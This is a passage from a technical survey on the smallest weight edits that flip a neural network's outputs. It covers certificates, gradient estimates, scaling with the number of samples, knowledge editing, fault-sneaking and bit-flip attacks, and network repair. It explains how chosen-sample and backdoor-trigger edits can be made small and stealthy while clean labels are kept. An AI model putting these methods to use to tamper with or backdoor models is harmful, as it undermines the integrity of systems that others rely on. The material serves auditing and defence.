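*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that avoids the search over ε. For the last layer, the margin can change by at most 2ε times the sum of the features, which are never negative after ReLU. For an earlier layer, the formula multiplies ε by the sum of that layer's inputs and by a norm for each later matrix. The paper also gives versions for several layers at once.

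The last-layer formula agrees with the L2 calculation when all features are equal. For example, 100 features that each equal 1 have an L2 norm of 10 and a sum of 100. With a margin of 4, the label can flip only if ε is at least 4 / (2 × 100) = 0.02. Changing 200 weights by 0.02 each gives an edit with an L2 norm of 0.02 × √200, which is again 0.28. When the features are unequal, the best edit for one norm is not the best for the other.

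An L∞ certificate also applies in L2, because an edit's L2 norm is never smaller than its L∞ norm. The resulting bound is weak, though. In this example it would rule out only edits with an L2 norm below 0.02, and the true minimum is fourteen times that.

Newer certificates are considerably tighter. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) includes a method called ModelStar in a general verification tool. ModelStar records how the possible outputs depend on each altered weight, instead of keeping only a range for each neuron. This can tighten the bounds when two neurons depend on the same weight, because they may be unable to reach their extreme values at the same time. For one fixed input and one altered layer, ModelStar describes that layer's possible outputs exactly, and the bounds can become loose only after that layer.

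Tumlin and colleagues compared ModelStar with the two older methods on 100 images, using a digit classifier with five hidden layers. When every weight in the fourth layer could move by 0.2% of the layer's weight range, ModelStar certified 69 images and Weng and colleagues' method certified 13. The 31 images ModelStar did not certify remain undecided, because a failed certificate does not show that a harmful edit exists. The comparison altered one layer at a time, so its certificates do not cover an attacker who can change every layer. Computation grows quickly when layers are wide or several are altered, and ModelStar cannot yet be used on today's language models because it does not support attention.

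### Large models

For large models, Evans and Tanner replace the exact inverse with a local approximation. They compute the Jacobian, a table of slopes for how much each logit changes with a small change in each output of the edited layer. They treat those slopes as constant and solve for the smallest change in the layer's output that would produce the target logits. Unlike the exact formula, this works when the later layers are not invertible, and it picks the smallest of the many possible changes in a wide layer.

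An auditor who only needs the size of the smallest change that flips the sample can simplify this further by dropping the target logits. If G is the list of slopes of the margin with respect to every weight the attacker may change, the estimated minimum is m / ‖G‖. For the last layer, ‖G‖ is √2‖z‖, so the estimate is exact. Computing the estimate takes one backward pass through the network for each wrong class considered, the same operation that training uses to compute slopes.

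The slopes also account for a complication in language models, which apply the same matrix at every token of a prompt. A single prompt therefore sends many different inputs through one inner layer, and an edit affects all of them. Wurm describes the same effect for memory faults, where an error in a weight stored once affects every place the weight is used. Because the single-sample formula uses only one list z, it fits the last layer of a language model, where only the final position determines the next token, better than it fits the inner layers.

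Evans and Tanner applied the Jacobian method to Phi-2, a Microsoft language model with 32 blocks of layers. Later layers, such as layer 30, needed smaller changes than earlier ones, which matches how the model behaved when they compressed it. They call the method a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate, because the slopes hold only while the change is small enough to leave the pattern of active neurons mostly intact. The estimate can be too high or too low. In the two-weight example, m / ‖G‖ gives 5.66, twice the true minimum.

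An auditor can easily check the estimate in one direction by applying the calculated edit, running the model, and scaling the edit up or down until the label just flips. The size of that edit is an upper bound on the minimum, however rough the approximation was.

### How much samples differ

These formulas all divide the margin by a measure of how strongly it responds to the weights, so a sample with a large margin can still be easy to flip. In the last layer, for example, flipping a sample with a margin of 4 and features of length 10 takes a weight change of 0.28, while flipping one with a margin of 6 and features of length 20 takes only 0.21.

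In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar quantity on a large set of images. They wanted to predict, without running a data poisoning attack, which test images an attacker could most easily get misclassified. To calculate the "poisoning distance" of an image, they computed the gradient that would make a clean model more likely to give a chosen wrong label, then found how far the weights had to move along it in a single step before the label flipped.

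The poisoning distance is a step size. Multiplying it by the length of the gradient, which varies between samples, gives the L2 norm of the weight change. In the last layer of a confident model, the sample with a margin of 4 and features of length 10 has a poisoning distance of about 0.02. If the features were twice as long, the L2 minimum would halve, but the poisoning distance would fall to a quarter. Even the converted figure is only an upper bound on the minimum, because the search follows one direction.

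Xu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs in ten classes. They chose 100 images per class, half classified very consistently during training and half very inconsistently, and tried all nine wrong labels for each. They excluded 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations because the clean model already gave the wrong label, so the required change was zero. For each class, they then reported the average required change for the wrong labels that were hardest and easiest to induce by data poisoning. These averages ranged from 0.085 to 0.137. The standard deviations within each group were large, from 0.026 to 0.048, so many images needed a much smaller change than their group's average.

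The distance predicted the success of real data poisoning fairly well, with exceptions. For ships, the hardest wrong label had an average distance of 0.119 and a 67% success rate, while the easiest had a distance of 0.085 and a 93% success rate. For horses, the larger distance had the higher success rate, with 87% at 0.137 and 69% at 0.106. Some mismatch is unsurprising, since data poisoning changes the weights only indirectly, through training, and cannot move them freely along the gradient.

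The model's final confidence was a poor guide to how easily a sample could be flipped. In one comparison, the model's average confidence in the correct class was 0.9985 for a group of airplane images, and 46.8% of attacks made it label them as birds. Attacks on another group, with a higher confidence of 0.9999, succeeded 90.5% of the time. An auditor who tests only the samples with the lowest confidence may therefore miss some that are easy to flip. The auditor can instead compute the distances directly. Computing all nine for one image took 1.3 seconds on a single graphics processor, so 10,000 images would take under four hours.

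## Calculating how the change grows with the number of samples

An edit that flips several samples has to meet several requirements with the same set of weights. The formulas for one sample extend to this case, where the size of the edit depends on the number of samples and on how much their required changes overlap.

### Editing one layer for many samples

For one sample, the smallest change to a layer is u zᵀ / ‖z‖², where z is the layer's input and u is the change needed in its output. Evans and Tanner give the many-sample version:

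ΔW = M R†.

Each column of R holds the layer's input for one sample. The matching column of M holds the required change in output, which is all zeros if that sample's output must stay the same. R† is the pseudoinverse of R, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If no input is a linear combination of the others, R† = (RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ, which for a single column z is again zᵀ / ‖z‖².

Any other matrix that meets the same requirements equals M R† + Q, where Q has no effect on the listed inputs. Q is perpendicular to M R†, so their squared norms add, and any nonzero Q makes the edit larger.

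An exact solution exists when the required changes follow every linear relation among the inputs. For example, two samples with identical inputs at this layer must have identical required changes, and if one input is the sum of two others, its required change must be the sum of theirs. Independent inputs have no such relations, so a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers can meet any requirements on up to 4,096 independent inputs. Any larger set of inputs contains relations. When the required changes violate these relations, M R† gives the edit with the smallest total squared error, or the smallest such edit if there are several. That edit may leave some samples unflipped, but flipping them all may still be possible, because M specifies only one set of target outputs and another set might have an exact solution.

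The rank of the edit is at most the number of altered samples, because M has non-zero columns only for those samples and multiplying by R† cannot raise its rank. An edit that flips the outputs on 10 samples and preserves them on 990 others therefore has rank at most 10. The rank does not limit the edit's size, since multiplying an edit by 100 leaves its rank unchanged.

The edit can be very large when R has small singular values. A small singular value means that some combination of the inputs nearly cancels out, and the pseudoinverse divides by that value. For example, two inputs of length 10 with a cosine of 0.98 point in almost the same direction. The singular values are 14.1, for what the inputs share, and 1.41, for the difference between them. Raising one of the layer's outputs by 2 on both samples takes a weight change of 0.20, the same as for one sample alone. Raising it by 2 on one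 sample and lowering it by 2 on the other takes a change of 2.0, because the edit can only use the small difference between the inputs.

Evans and Tanner use this effect to explain part of their ten-layer test, in which the required edit grew with depth after the second layer. The output change they wanted increasingly depended on directions with small singular values. An attacker who can choose the target outputs may be able to avoid those directions.

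### Changing every weight at once

Edits that span several layers have no closed formula. An auditor can still estimate their size by treating each margin as a straight-line function of the weights, as the estimate m / ‖G‖ does for one sample. With n samples, the calculation uses two quantities:

- J is a table with one row per sample and one column per weight. Row i is the gradient for sample i, which lists how fast its margin falls as each weight increases.
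- m is now a list with one number per sample, which is how far that sample's margin has to fall.

An edit Δθ lowers the margins by JΔθ, so the attacker wants the smallest Δθ for which JΔθ = m. Any part of Δθ that is perpendicular to all the gradients adds length without moving a margin. The smallest edit is therefore a combination of the gradients, Δθ = Jᵀa, where a is a list of n coefficients. Substituting this into the condition gives JJᵀa = m, so a = (JJᵀ)⁻¹m. The squared norm of the edit is aᵀJJᵀa, which gives

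‖Δθ‖ = √(mᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹m).

The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the raised −1 marks its inverse. JJᵀ is an n × n matrix, however many weights the model has. Its diagonal holds the squared length of each gradient. Each other entry is the dot product of two gradients, which is positive if lowering one margin along its gradient also lowers the other. With one sample, the formula reduces to m / ‖G‖.

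The formula gives the smallest edit that lowers every margin by exactly the required amount, but an attack also works if some margins fall further. Suppose two gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, and the margins have to fall by 1 and 0.2. The formula gives a distance of 1.89, because the edit has to keep the second margin from falling by more than 0.2. Moving a distance of 1 along the first gradient lowers the margins by 1 and 0.9, which is enough. The formula gives the true minimum of the straight-line problem when no coefficient in a is negative. Otherwise it overstates the minimum, and the auditor should instead find the smallest edit that lowers the margins by at least m.

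### Samples that help or hinder each other

Suppose every gradient has length 1 and every margin has to fall by 1, so that flipping any one sample takes an edit of norm 1. Flipping two samples whose gradients have cosine ρ then costs

√(2 / (1 + ρ)).

At ρ = 1, the same edit flips both samples, so the smallest edit that flips both has norm 1. At ρ = 0, the gradients are perpendicular and the smallest norm is 1.41. At ρ = −0.9 it is 4.47, although the norms of the two separate edits add up to only 2. Applying both separate edits fails here because each undoes most of the other's effect, so each margin falls by only 0.1. The sum of the two edits has norm 0.447 and has to be ten times as large to flip both samples. The smallest norm for flipping both samples exceeds the sum of the separate norms whenever ρ is below −0.5.

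Such conflicts are easy to create in the last layer, where the straight-line formula is exact. For example, swapping the labels of a cat photograph and a dog photograph whose features have a cosine of 0.9 gives gradients with a cosine of −0.9. If the attacker wants "dog" for two photographs of cats, the gradients don't conflict, because their cosine equals the cosine between the photographs' features, which cannot be negative after ReLU. Two flips with no class in common, such as cat to dog and horse to truck, have perpendicular gradients however similar the photographs are.

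For n samples with the same cosine ρ between every pair, the best edit is a multiple of the sum of the gradients. That sum lowers each margin by 1 + (n − 1)ρ and has length √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). Dividing the length by the fall gives the cost:

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

| Samples | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.03 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.15 | 1.41 |
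| No limit | grows without end | 3.16 | 1.41 |

With any positive ρ, the required weight change levels off at 1/√ρ times the change for one sample. Even a cosine of 0.01 reduces the change for 100 samples from 10 times to 7.1 times the single-sample change, and it can't exceed 10 times however many samples are added.

Samples usually differ in how hard they are to flip. If their gradients are perpendicular, the squares of their minimum weight changes add, so the hardest samples account for most of the total. The three photographs with single-sample minima of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would together need a change of √(0.04 + 0.25 + 0.81) = 1.05, only 17% more than the hardest one alone.

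### Adding clean samples

Now suppose the attacker wants to flip one sample without moving the margin of one clean sample. If their gradients have cosine ρ, the cost rises from 1 to

1 / √(1 − ρ²),

which is 2.29 at ρ = 0.9. The edit can use only the part of the attacked sample's gradient that is perpendicular to the clean one, and that part has a length of 0.44. With many clean samples, the edit can use only the part that no combination of the clean gradients can reproduce. If there is no such part, the straight-line problem has no solution.

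Real attacks only need to keep the clean sample's label, which takes a smaller edit than keeping its margin fixed. At ρ = 0.9, the plain edit has norm 1 and lowers the clean margin by 0.9. If that margin started at 2, it ends at 1.1, so the label stays the same and the plain edit is enough. If it started at 0.5, the edit has to limit the fall to just under 0.5, which raises the norm to 1.36. At ρ = −0.9, the plain edit raises the clean margin, so it again keeps the label, whereas keeping the margin fixed would still require a norm of 2.29. If a model classifies ordinary inputs by wide margins, an attacker can therefore lower those margins considerably without changing the labels.

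### Unrelated samples and shared triggers

A chosen-sample attack on n unrelated samples should require a weight change about √n times as large as an attack on one typical sample. If one sample requires a relative L2 change of 1%, a hundred unrelated ones should require about 10%. An auditor cannot treat 10% as a lower bound, because an attacker may pick samples whose gradients partly align. If each pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.1, a hundred samples would require about 3%.

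A backdoor has to work on far more inputs, but those inputs share a trigger. Suppose that adding the trigger changes every input's gradient by the same list t. An edit that leaves all the clean margins alone has no effect along the clean gradients, so it can lower the triggered margins only through t, and it lowers them all equally. An edit large enough for the hardest triggered input therefore works on the rest, and the cost is

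(largest triggered margin) / (length of the part of t that the clean gradients cannot reproduce).

The number of triggered inputs does not appear in this formula, so the required weight change levels off as inputs are added. The level depends on how distinct the trigger is from clean inputs. Each unit of margin requires a change of 1.67 if the distinct part of t has length 0.6, and a change of 10 if it has length 0.1. Real triggers do not affect every input equally, and a longer list is likely to include harder inputs, so the required change should still grow slowly. An attacker who accepts a 99% success rate can ignore the hardest 1% of inputs.

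### Where the straight-line estimate fails

The gradients in J are computed at the model's original weights, and they change as the weights move. If they change by at most β per unit of distance, the error in a predicted margin is at most ½β‖Δθ‖². For unrelated samples, ‖Δθ‖² grows in proportion to n, so this bound on each sample's error is 100 times as large with 100 samples as with one, while each margin still has to fall by the same amount. The estimate is therefore least reliable for large sets of unrelated samples, where it predicts the largest edits.

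As with a single sample, the estimate can be too high or too low. J also tracks only one wrong class per sample, and during a large edit a third class may overtake both that class and the correct one. This is a problem only for an attacker who wants a particular wrong label. An auditor can recompute the gradients at the edited weights and correct the edit until every sample flips. The size of the corrected edit is then an upper bound on the minimum.

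*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that the wider a network is, the more closely its training matches that of a straight-line approximation around its starting weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that gradient descent on such an approximation, with a squared-error loss and independent gradients, ends at the solution closest to the starting weights. Under those conditions, ordinary training finds the smallest edit without any penalty on its size.

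Language models do not always behave this way during fine-tuning. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. The bound is tighter when the model's gradients change slowly and its initial outputs are close to the targets. Penalizing distance from the original weights narrows the gap, although too strong a penalty can hurt performance on the new task. Jin and colleagues used a similar penalty in their attacks, so the estimate is more plausible for those attacks than for unrestricted fine-tuning.

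### Tests on networks trained from scratch

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how far a network's weights move as the training set grows. They trained five-layer digit classifiers and stopped each run when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule resembles the case where all samples require equal changes. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, so training on ten times as many images moved the weights at least 2.5 times as far, compared with 3.2 times under the √n rule.

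The result supports growth near √n. The distance did not level off, as one might have expected with related, correctly labelled images, which is a reason not to assume that loosely related samples will share most of the weight change they need. However, the weights had moved a long way from a random start, and training may not have found the smallest change.

How far the weights must move also depends on the labels. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) studied wide two-layer networks and derived the expression yᵀH⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels and H corresponds to JJᵀ. On pairs of classes from two image collections, the true labels aligned with the directions in which H is largest much more than random labels did. Because the expression divides by H, random labels require more movement.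 Arbitrary wrong labels in a chosen-sample attack resemble random labels, whereas a backdoor imposes a simple rule.

The theory's upper bound on the error on new data is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n). This bound shrinks as the training set grows if yᵀH⁻¹y levels off, but not if yᵀH⁻¹y keeps growing in proportion to n. In this theory, a weight change that levels off therefore goes together with a rule that works on unseen inputs, as a backdoor must.

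### Editing thousands of facts together

Researchers who update facts in language models solve nearly the same problem, and they have measured it with thousands of samples. In an example from *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), the goal is for a model to complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". Gradient descent first finds an output of one inner layer that would produce the new answer. A closed-form formula then gives the change to that layer's matrix needed to produce this output.

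MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), does this for many facts at once while trying to preserve the layer's outputs on other text. In the notation used above, its change to one matrix is

ΔW = M Rᵀ(RRᵀ + λC)⁻¹,

where C summarises the inputs to preserve and λ sets how much they count. If C treated all directions equally and λ shrank towards zero, this would become M R†. MEMIT accepts small errors on the new facts because, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains, thousands of exact requirements would probably conflict or severely damage the model.

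*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that two other methods are limiting cases of the same formula. As λ approaches zero with the real C, the formula becomes EMMET (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024), which meets every new requirement exactly. EMMET minimises the disturbance to the preserved outputs, so the edit's L2 norm can be larger than that of M R†. As λ grows without limit, the formula becomes *AlphaEdit* (2024), which restricts the edit to directions that are absent from the preserved inputs. This restriction is the many-sample counterpart of requiring that clean margins do not move.

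The same paper reports the norms of edited matrices in Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. Its editing procedure is designed to match the result of editing in all the facts so far at once. If the edit is roughly perpendicular to the original matrix, the squared norm of the edited matrix is roughly the sum of the squared norms of the original and the edit. If the edit's norm also grows as √n, the squared norm of the edited matrix should rise by about the same amount for each added fact. The figures below are for layer 4, where the norm grew most, on two standard collections of facts.

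| Facts edited | ZsRE: norm | ZsRE: squared norm | CounterFact: norm | CounterFact: squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 28,224 | 170 | 28,900 |
| 4,000 | 183 | 33,489 | 188 | 35,344 |
| 7,000 | 196 | 38,416 | 202 | 40,804 |
| 10,000 | 208 | 43,264 | 212 | 44,944 |

On ZsRE the steps are nearly equal (5,265, 4,927 and 4,848), as the √n rule predicts. On CounterFact they shrink from 6,444 to 4,140. Part of this decrease may come from unmet requirements, since the success rate fell from 98.8% at 1,000 facts to 91.3% at 10,000.

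Extending the early trend back to zero edits gives an original norm of about 163 for both collections. On that estimate, editing 1,000 facts changed the matrix by 26% to 30% of its original norm, and editing 10,000 facts changed it by about 80%. These percentages refer to one matrix, not the whole model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also prove that the norm after a joint edit stays below a fixed limit however many facts the editor adds. The proof assumes that the facts' inputs eventually fill every direction in the layer, so it is compatible with √n growth for shorter lists. In LLaMA-3-8B, another model they edited, the layer takes in 14,336 numbers, so 10,000 facts cannot fill every direction. The limit applies to much longer lists, for which the layer generally cannot meet all the requirements and the edit is a compromise among them.

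### Editing facts one after another

Sequential edits can change the weights far more than a joint edit. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that the norm of one matrix in GPT-J, an older language model, rose from 105.51 to 20,946.66 over 10,000 sequential edits without protection. Gupta and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 facts. After 10,000 facts, MEMIT had raised the norms of the edited matrices to more than ten times their original values, and AlphaEdit had doubled them. If a matrix's norm grows to ten times its original value, its relative L2 change is at least 900%.

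The growth can compound. In the simplest version of the update, each edit changes the matrix's squared norm by

(‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²,

where k is the layer's input for the fact, and v_old and v_new are its outputs before and after the edit. If each new output is longer than the old one by a steady proportion, the squared norm grows exponentially. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) predicts this pattern, and its measurements fit it. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove slower limits for sequential methods, linear for those that ignore earlier edits and logarithmic for those that protect them. Those limits assume that the required changes stay bounded in size, which can fail as a model approaches collapse.

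An attacker who knows all the samples in advance can solve for them together, so sequential norms are a poor guide to the smallest possible attack. They also include more change than is needed to flip an output. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave facts edited with EMMET an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in training. Stopping the search for the new output once the wanted answer became the most likely reduced the average to 0.61.

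## Flipping several chosen samples: measured costs

Few experiments have varied the number of chosen samples, and most of those report the number of changed weights or flipped bits instead of an L2 norm. In the most detailed early experiment, on the 2019 fault sneaking attack, Zhao and colleagues varied both the number of images to flip and the number to protect.

### The fault sneaking attack

The attack starts from a list of R images. The first S have to take wrong labels that the attacker picks, and the other R − S have to keep their correct labels. The attacker looks for the edit δ that minimises

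D(δ) + G(θ + δ).

D is the size of the edit, measured as either the number of changed parameters or the L2 norm. For each image, G adds the amount by which the wanted label's logit trails the highest other logit, or zero once the wanted label leads. G only penalizes missing the wanted label, so the search may leave an image unflipped if flipping it would take too large an edit.

ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, handles D and G in turn by keeping two copies of the edit. In each round it shrinks the first copy, either by setting small changes to zero or by scaling the whole edit down. It then adjusts the second copy towards producing the required labels while keeping it close to the first. A correction term accumulates while the copies differ and pulls them together. This split lets the attacker minimise the number of changed parameters, a count that has no useful gradient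 for ordinary gradient descent.

Zhao and colleagues attacked two small networks with the same design, four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 99.5% accuracy, and the other classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 79.5% accuracy. In the first test on the digit classifier, they edited one layer at a time, and flipped every image on the list while protecting none.

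| Layer edited | Parameters in layer | Changed, 1 image | Changed, 4 images | Changed, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
| Second fully connected | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
| Last | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

Flipping 16 times as many images required changing 6.3 to 8.6 times as many parameters. In the last layer, the edit for 16 images changed 87% of the parameters. The √n prediction concerns the L2 norm, so these counts neither confirm nor contradict it.

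Changing only biases can flip far fewer images than changing only weights. Zhao and colleagues flipped one image by changing two biases and two images by changing four, but they could not flip four images with biases alone. A bias edit adds the same ten numbers to the logits of every image, so it cannot raise the score for "3" on one image and lower it on another. When they changed only weights, flipping 1, 2, 4 and 8 images took 236, 458, 715 and 1,644 changes, and every attack succeeded.

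### The limit of about ten images

When Zhao and colleagues also required the attack to leave the classifications of other images unchanged, nearly all the chosen images flipped as long as their number, S, was below 10. For larger S, the number of flipped images stayed at around 10, so the success rate fell. They call this limit the network's tolerance for sneaking faults.

The figure probably reflects the search more than the network's limits. The last layer has ten classes and 2,010 parameters, so it takes 200 inputs and has one bias per class. Its parameters can be set to give any chosen outputs on up to 200 images, provided their inputs to the layer are linearly independent. With R at 50 or 100, an edit that flips all 16 images and protects the rest should therefore exist, unless some of those inputs are dependent. But that edit may be very large, because images of the same digit usually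 give the last layer similar inputs. A search that penalises size can return a smaller edit that flips only ten.

How much damage the attack did elsewhere depended heavily on how many images it protected. These are the accuracies on the full test sets after the attack:

| Images on the list (R) | MNIST, S = 4 | MNIST, S = 16 | CIFAR-10, S = 4 | CIFAR-10, S = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.7% | 29.7% | 44.9% | 18.3% |
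| 200 | 95.4% | 92.6% | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 96.9% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

With S = 16 and R = 50, the attacker protected only 34 images, and the classifier's accuracy collapsed. Protecting 984 images brought accuracy on MNIST back to 96.9%, within 2.6 percentage points of the original. That figure overstates the attack's success, because at S = 16 only about ten of the chosen images would have flipped. Even the mildest attack, with one flip and 999 protected images, lowered MNIST accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 3.86 at best for the fault injection attack of 2017.

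### Why the L2 figures are not minima

Zhao and colleagues report L2 norms for only three combinations of S and R, all for the last layer of the digit classifier. They ran each combination twice, once minimising the number of changed parameters and once minimising the L2 norm.

| Flipped (S) | Protected (R − S) | Minimising count: changed | Minimising count: L2 | Minimising L2: changed | Minimising L2: L2 |
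|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,026 | 863 | 1,431 | 393 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,208 | 804 | 1,432 | 344 |
| 5 | 15 | 1,606 | 498 | 1,964 | 226 |

If the longer list of images includes the shorter one, the drop from 344 to 226 shows that the edit of size 344 was not the smallest that would work.

In the table, going from 5 to 15 protected images lowered the L2 norm but raised the number of changed parameters by about a third in both versions of the attack. This also fits badly with Zhao and colleagues' explanation for why fewer parameters changed as R rose from 200 to 1,000, which was that protecting more images keeps the edited model closer to the original. That drop occurred only in the digit classifier with S at 1, 2 or 4. Zhao and colleagues attributed its absence elsewhere to limited capacity, since a harder attack has to change nearly the whole layer. Limited capacity may explain why the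 searches behaved differently, but it cannot make a true minimum fall when constraints are added.

Local optima can trap a search when several layers change at once, but they don't explain the L2 result either. In the last layer, every logit is a linear function of the weights, so each label constraint is a linear inequality and the problem has only one minimum, the smallest L2 edit. A search that ran to completion with penalties strong enough to enforce the labels would have found it. More likely, the search stopped before it had fully shrunk the edit. The update rule may be the reason, because it divides the contribution of the label constraints by a quantity that grows with R. If the other settings stayed the same, the longer list led to shorter steps and less overshoot. Rerunning the ten-image attack with shorter steps would test this.

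The changes also look too large. An L2 norm of 393 over 1,431 parameters means a typical change of about 10 per parameter, while the weights of a trained image classifier are usually well below 1. Zhao and colleagues do not give the norm of the original layer, so the relative L2 change cannot be compared with an audit tolerance.

The fall from 393 to 344 between the first two rows, by contrast, could be real. Flipping five images seems to have taken a smaller weight change than flipping one, but R stayed at 10, so four images moved from the protected group to the attacked group. The five-flip problem therefore doesn't include all the constraints of the one-flip problem. Suppose the list includes four nearly identical images of a 7. Turning all four into 1s is easier than turning one into a 1 while the other three stay 7s. The minimum change can therefore rise or fall when S rises at a fixed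 R. To measure how much more change extra flips require, an experimenter would have to keep the same protected images and add new images to attack.

### Bit flips for one image and for a trigger

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, measured each attack by the number of bits it flips in the network's last layer. Their single-sample attack makes the network assign one unmodified image to a chosen wrong class. Their triggered-sample attack makes the network assign every image with a certain patch to the chosen class. The table gives average results for networks that store each weight in 8 bits. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and VGG, like ResNet, is a standard image classifier design.

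| Network and images | Single sample: bits flipped | Single sample: success | Triggered: bits flipped | Triggered: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.57 | 100% | 4.5 | 96.06% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 7.40 | 100% | 6.6 | 95.59% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 7.37 | 100% | 3.4 | 95.63% |
| VGG, ImageNet | 69.89 | 100% | 164.6 | 99.85% |

In three of the four cases, controlling thousands of triggered images took fewer flips than controlling one plain image. Extra demands can't reduce the number of flips an attack needs if the attacker's options stay the same, but the triggered attacker had more freedom. Bai and colleagues optimised the patch together with the bits, let the triggered attack edit the rows of every class while the single-sample attack could edit only two, and accepted a few failures. With a patch covering a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, the triggered attack needed an average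 of 0.1 flips, so the patch alone was nearly always enough to fool the unedited network.

The single-sample results are more useful for showing how much the number of flips depends on the optimiser. Bai and colleagues adapted the fault sneaking attack to the same networks and the same task of flipping one image. It needed 185.51 bit flips on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, 33 times as many as their own attack, and 441.21 on the ImageNet ResNet, 60 times as many. Fine-tuning the last layer with no limit on flips changed 277,424 bits on ImageNet to produce the same single error. An auditor who knew only the fault sneaking results would have overestimated the number of flips needed by a factor of at least 33.

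The number of bits needed to flip a single sample also depends on the network's width and how it was trained. Doubling the width raised it from 5.57 to 8.79 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.37 to 8.48 on ImageNet. A training method that pushes weights away from zero raised it to 18.93 and 51.11, respectively, but lowered accuracy somewhat.

None of these counts converts into an L2 norm, because the size of the change depends on which bit flips. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves the weight by half its range, 128 times as far as flipping the bottom bit.

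### Repairing a network is the same problem

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, formulate the repair of a network that misclassifies certain inputs as minimising the size of the weight change, ‖δ‖, subject to the edited network giving the right label on every input in a finite set. If the attacker's labels replace the right ones, this is the chosen-sample attack without a clean condition, so a method that computes the smallest repair can also compute the smallest attack.

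*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for finding provably minimal changes to one layer. When only one layer changes, its inputs are fixed for each sample, so only the weight changes are unknown. The method builds a new network that takes those weight changes as its input, then uses a verifier, a program that can prove whether any input in a given range produces a given output. If the verifier proves that no change of size 0.01 or less works, 0.01 is a certified lower bound on the size needed. Repeating the check with different sizes narrows the range that contains the minimum to any chosen tolerance.

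The method requires more computation as samples are added, because the verifier needs one copy of the new network for each sample and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Some vendors watermark a network by training it to give odd answers on a few secret inputs. In a use of the technique closer to attack, Goldberger and colleagues proposed measuring a watermark's strength by the smallest edit that removes it.

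Refaeli and Katz built on this method and compared repairs of one input with repairs of two. They ran 2,000 repairs of each kind on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons. They edited only the last layer and measured the largest change to any single weight.

| Inputs repaired | Average largest change | Range | Average accuracy afterwards | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0307 | 0.0029 to 0.1875 | 93.94% | 58.50% |
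| 2 | 0.0464 | 0.0039 to 0.2080 | 91.63% | 31.24% |

The second input raised the average repair size by 51%. The increase is probably real, because these figures are much closer to true minima than those of the fault sneaking attack. But it could occur even if the two repairs didn't interfere with each other. A repair of two inputs must be at least as large as the harder one needs alone, and the harder of two random inputs is harder than average. If the sizes for single inputs followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the larger of two would average exactly 1.5 times the mean, which would account for nearly all of the 51%. Computing the two single-input minima for each pair would show how much of the increase comes from interference.

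Refaeli and Katz also compared repairs that could change two layers. Across 100 repairs of each kind, the average size rose from 0.0133 for one input to 0.0463 for two, about 3.5 times as much. But to save time they had restricted the two-input repairs to fewer weights, which raises the minimum by itself. A single repair that changed three layers had a size of 0.25, far above the averages for one or two layers. Letting more layers change cannot raise the true minimum for a given input, and Refaeli and Katz attribute the result to the much larger search.

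Small repairs can do a lot of harm. One of the two-input repairs left the classifier with 31% accuracy. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives a toy example in which moving one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects the faulty input but can change the network's behaviour considerably elsewhere. The paper proposes minimising the network's loss on its original data, with the repair as a condition, instead of minimising the size of the edit. A stealthy attacker has the same reason to accept an edit larger than the minimum needed to flip the chosen samples.

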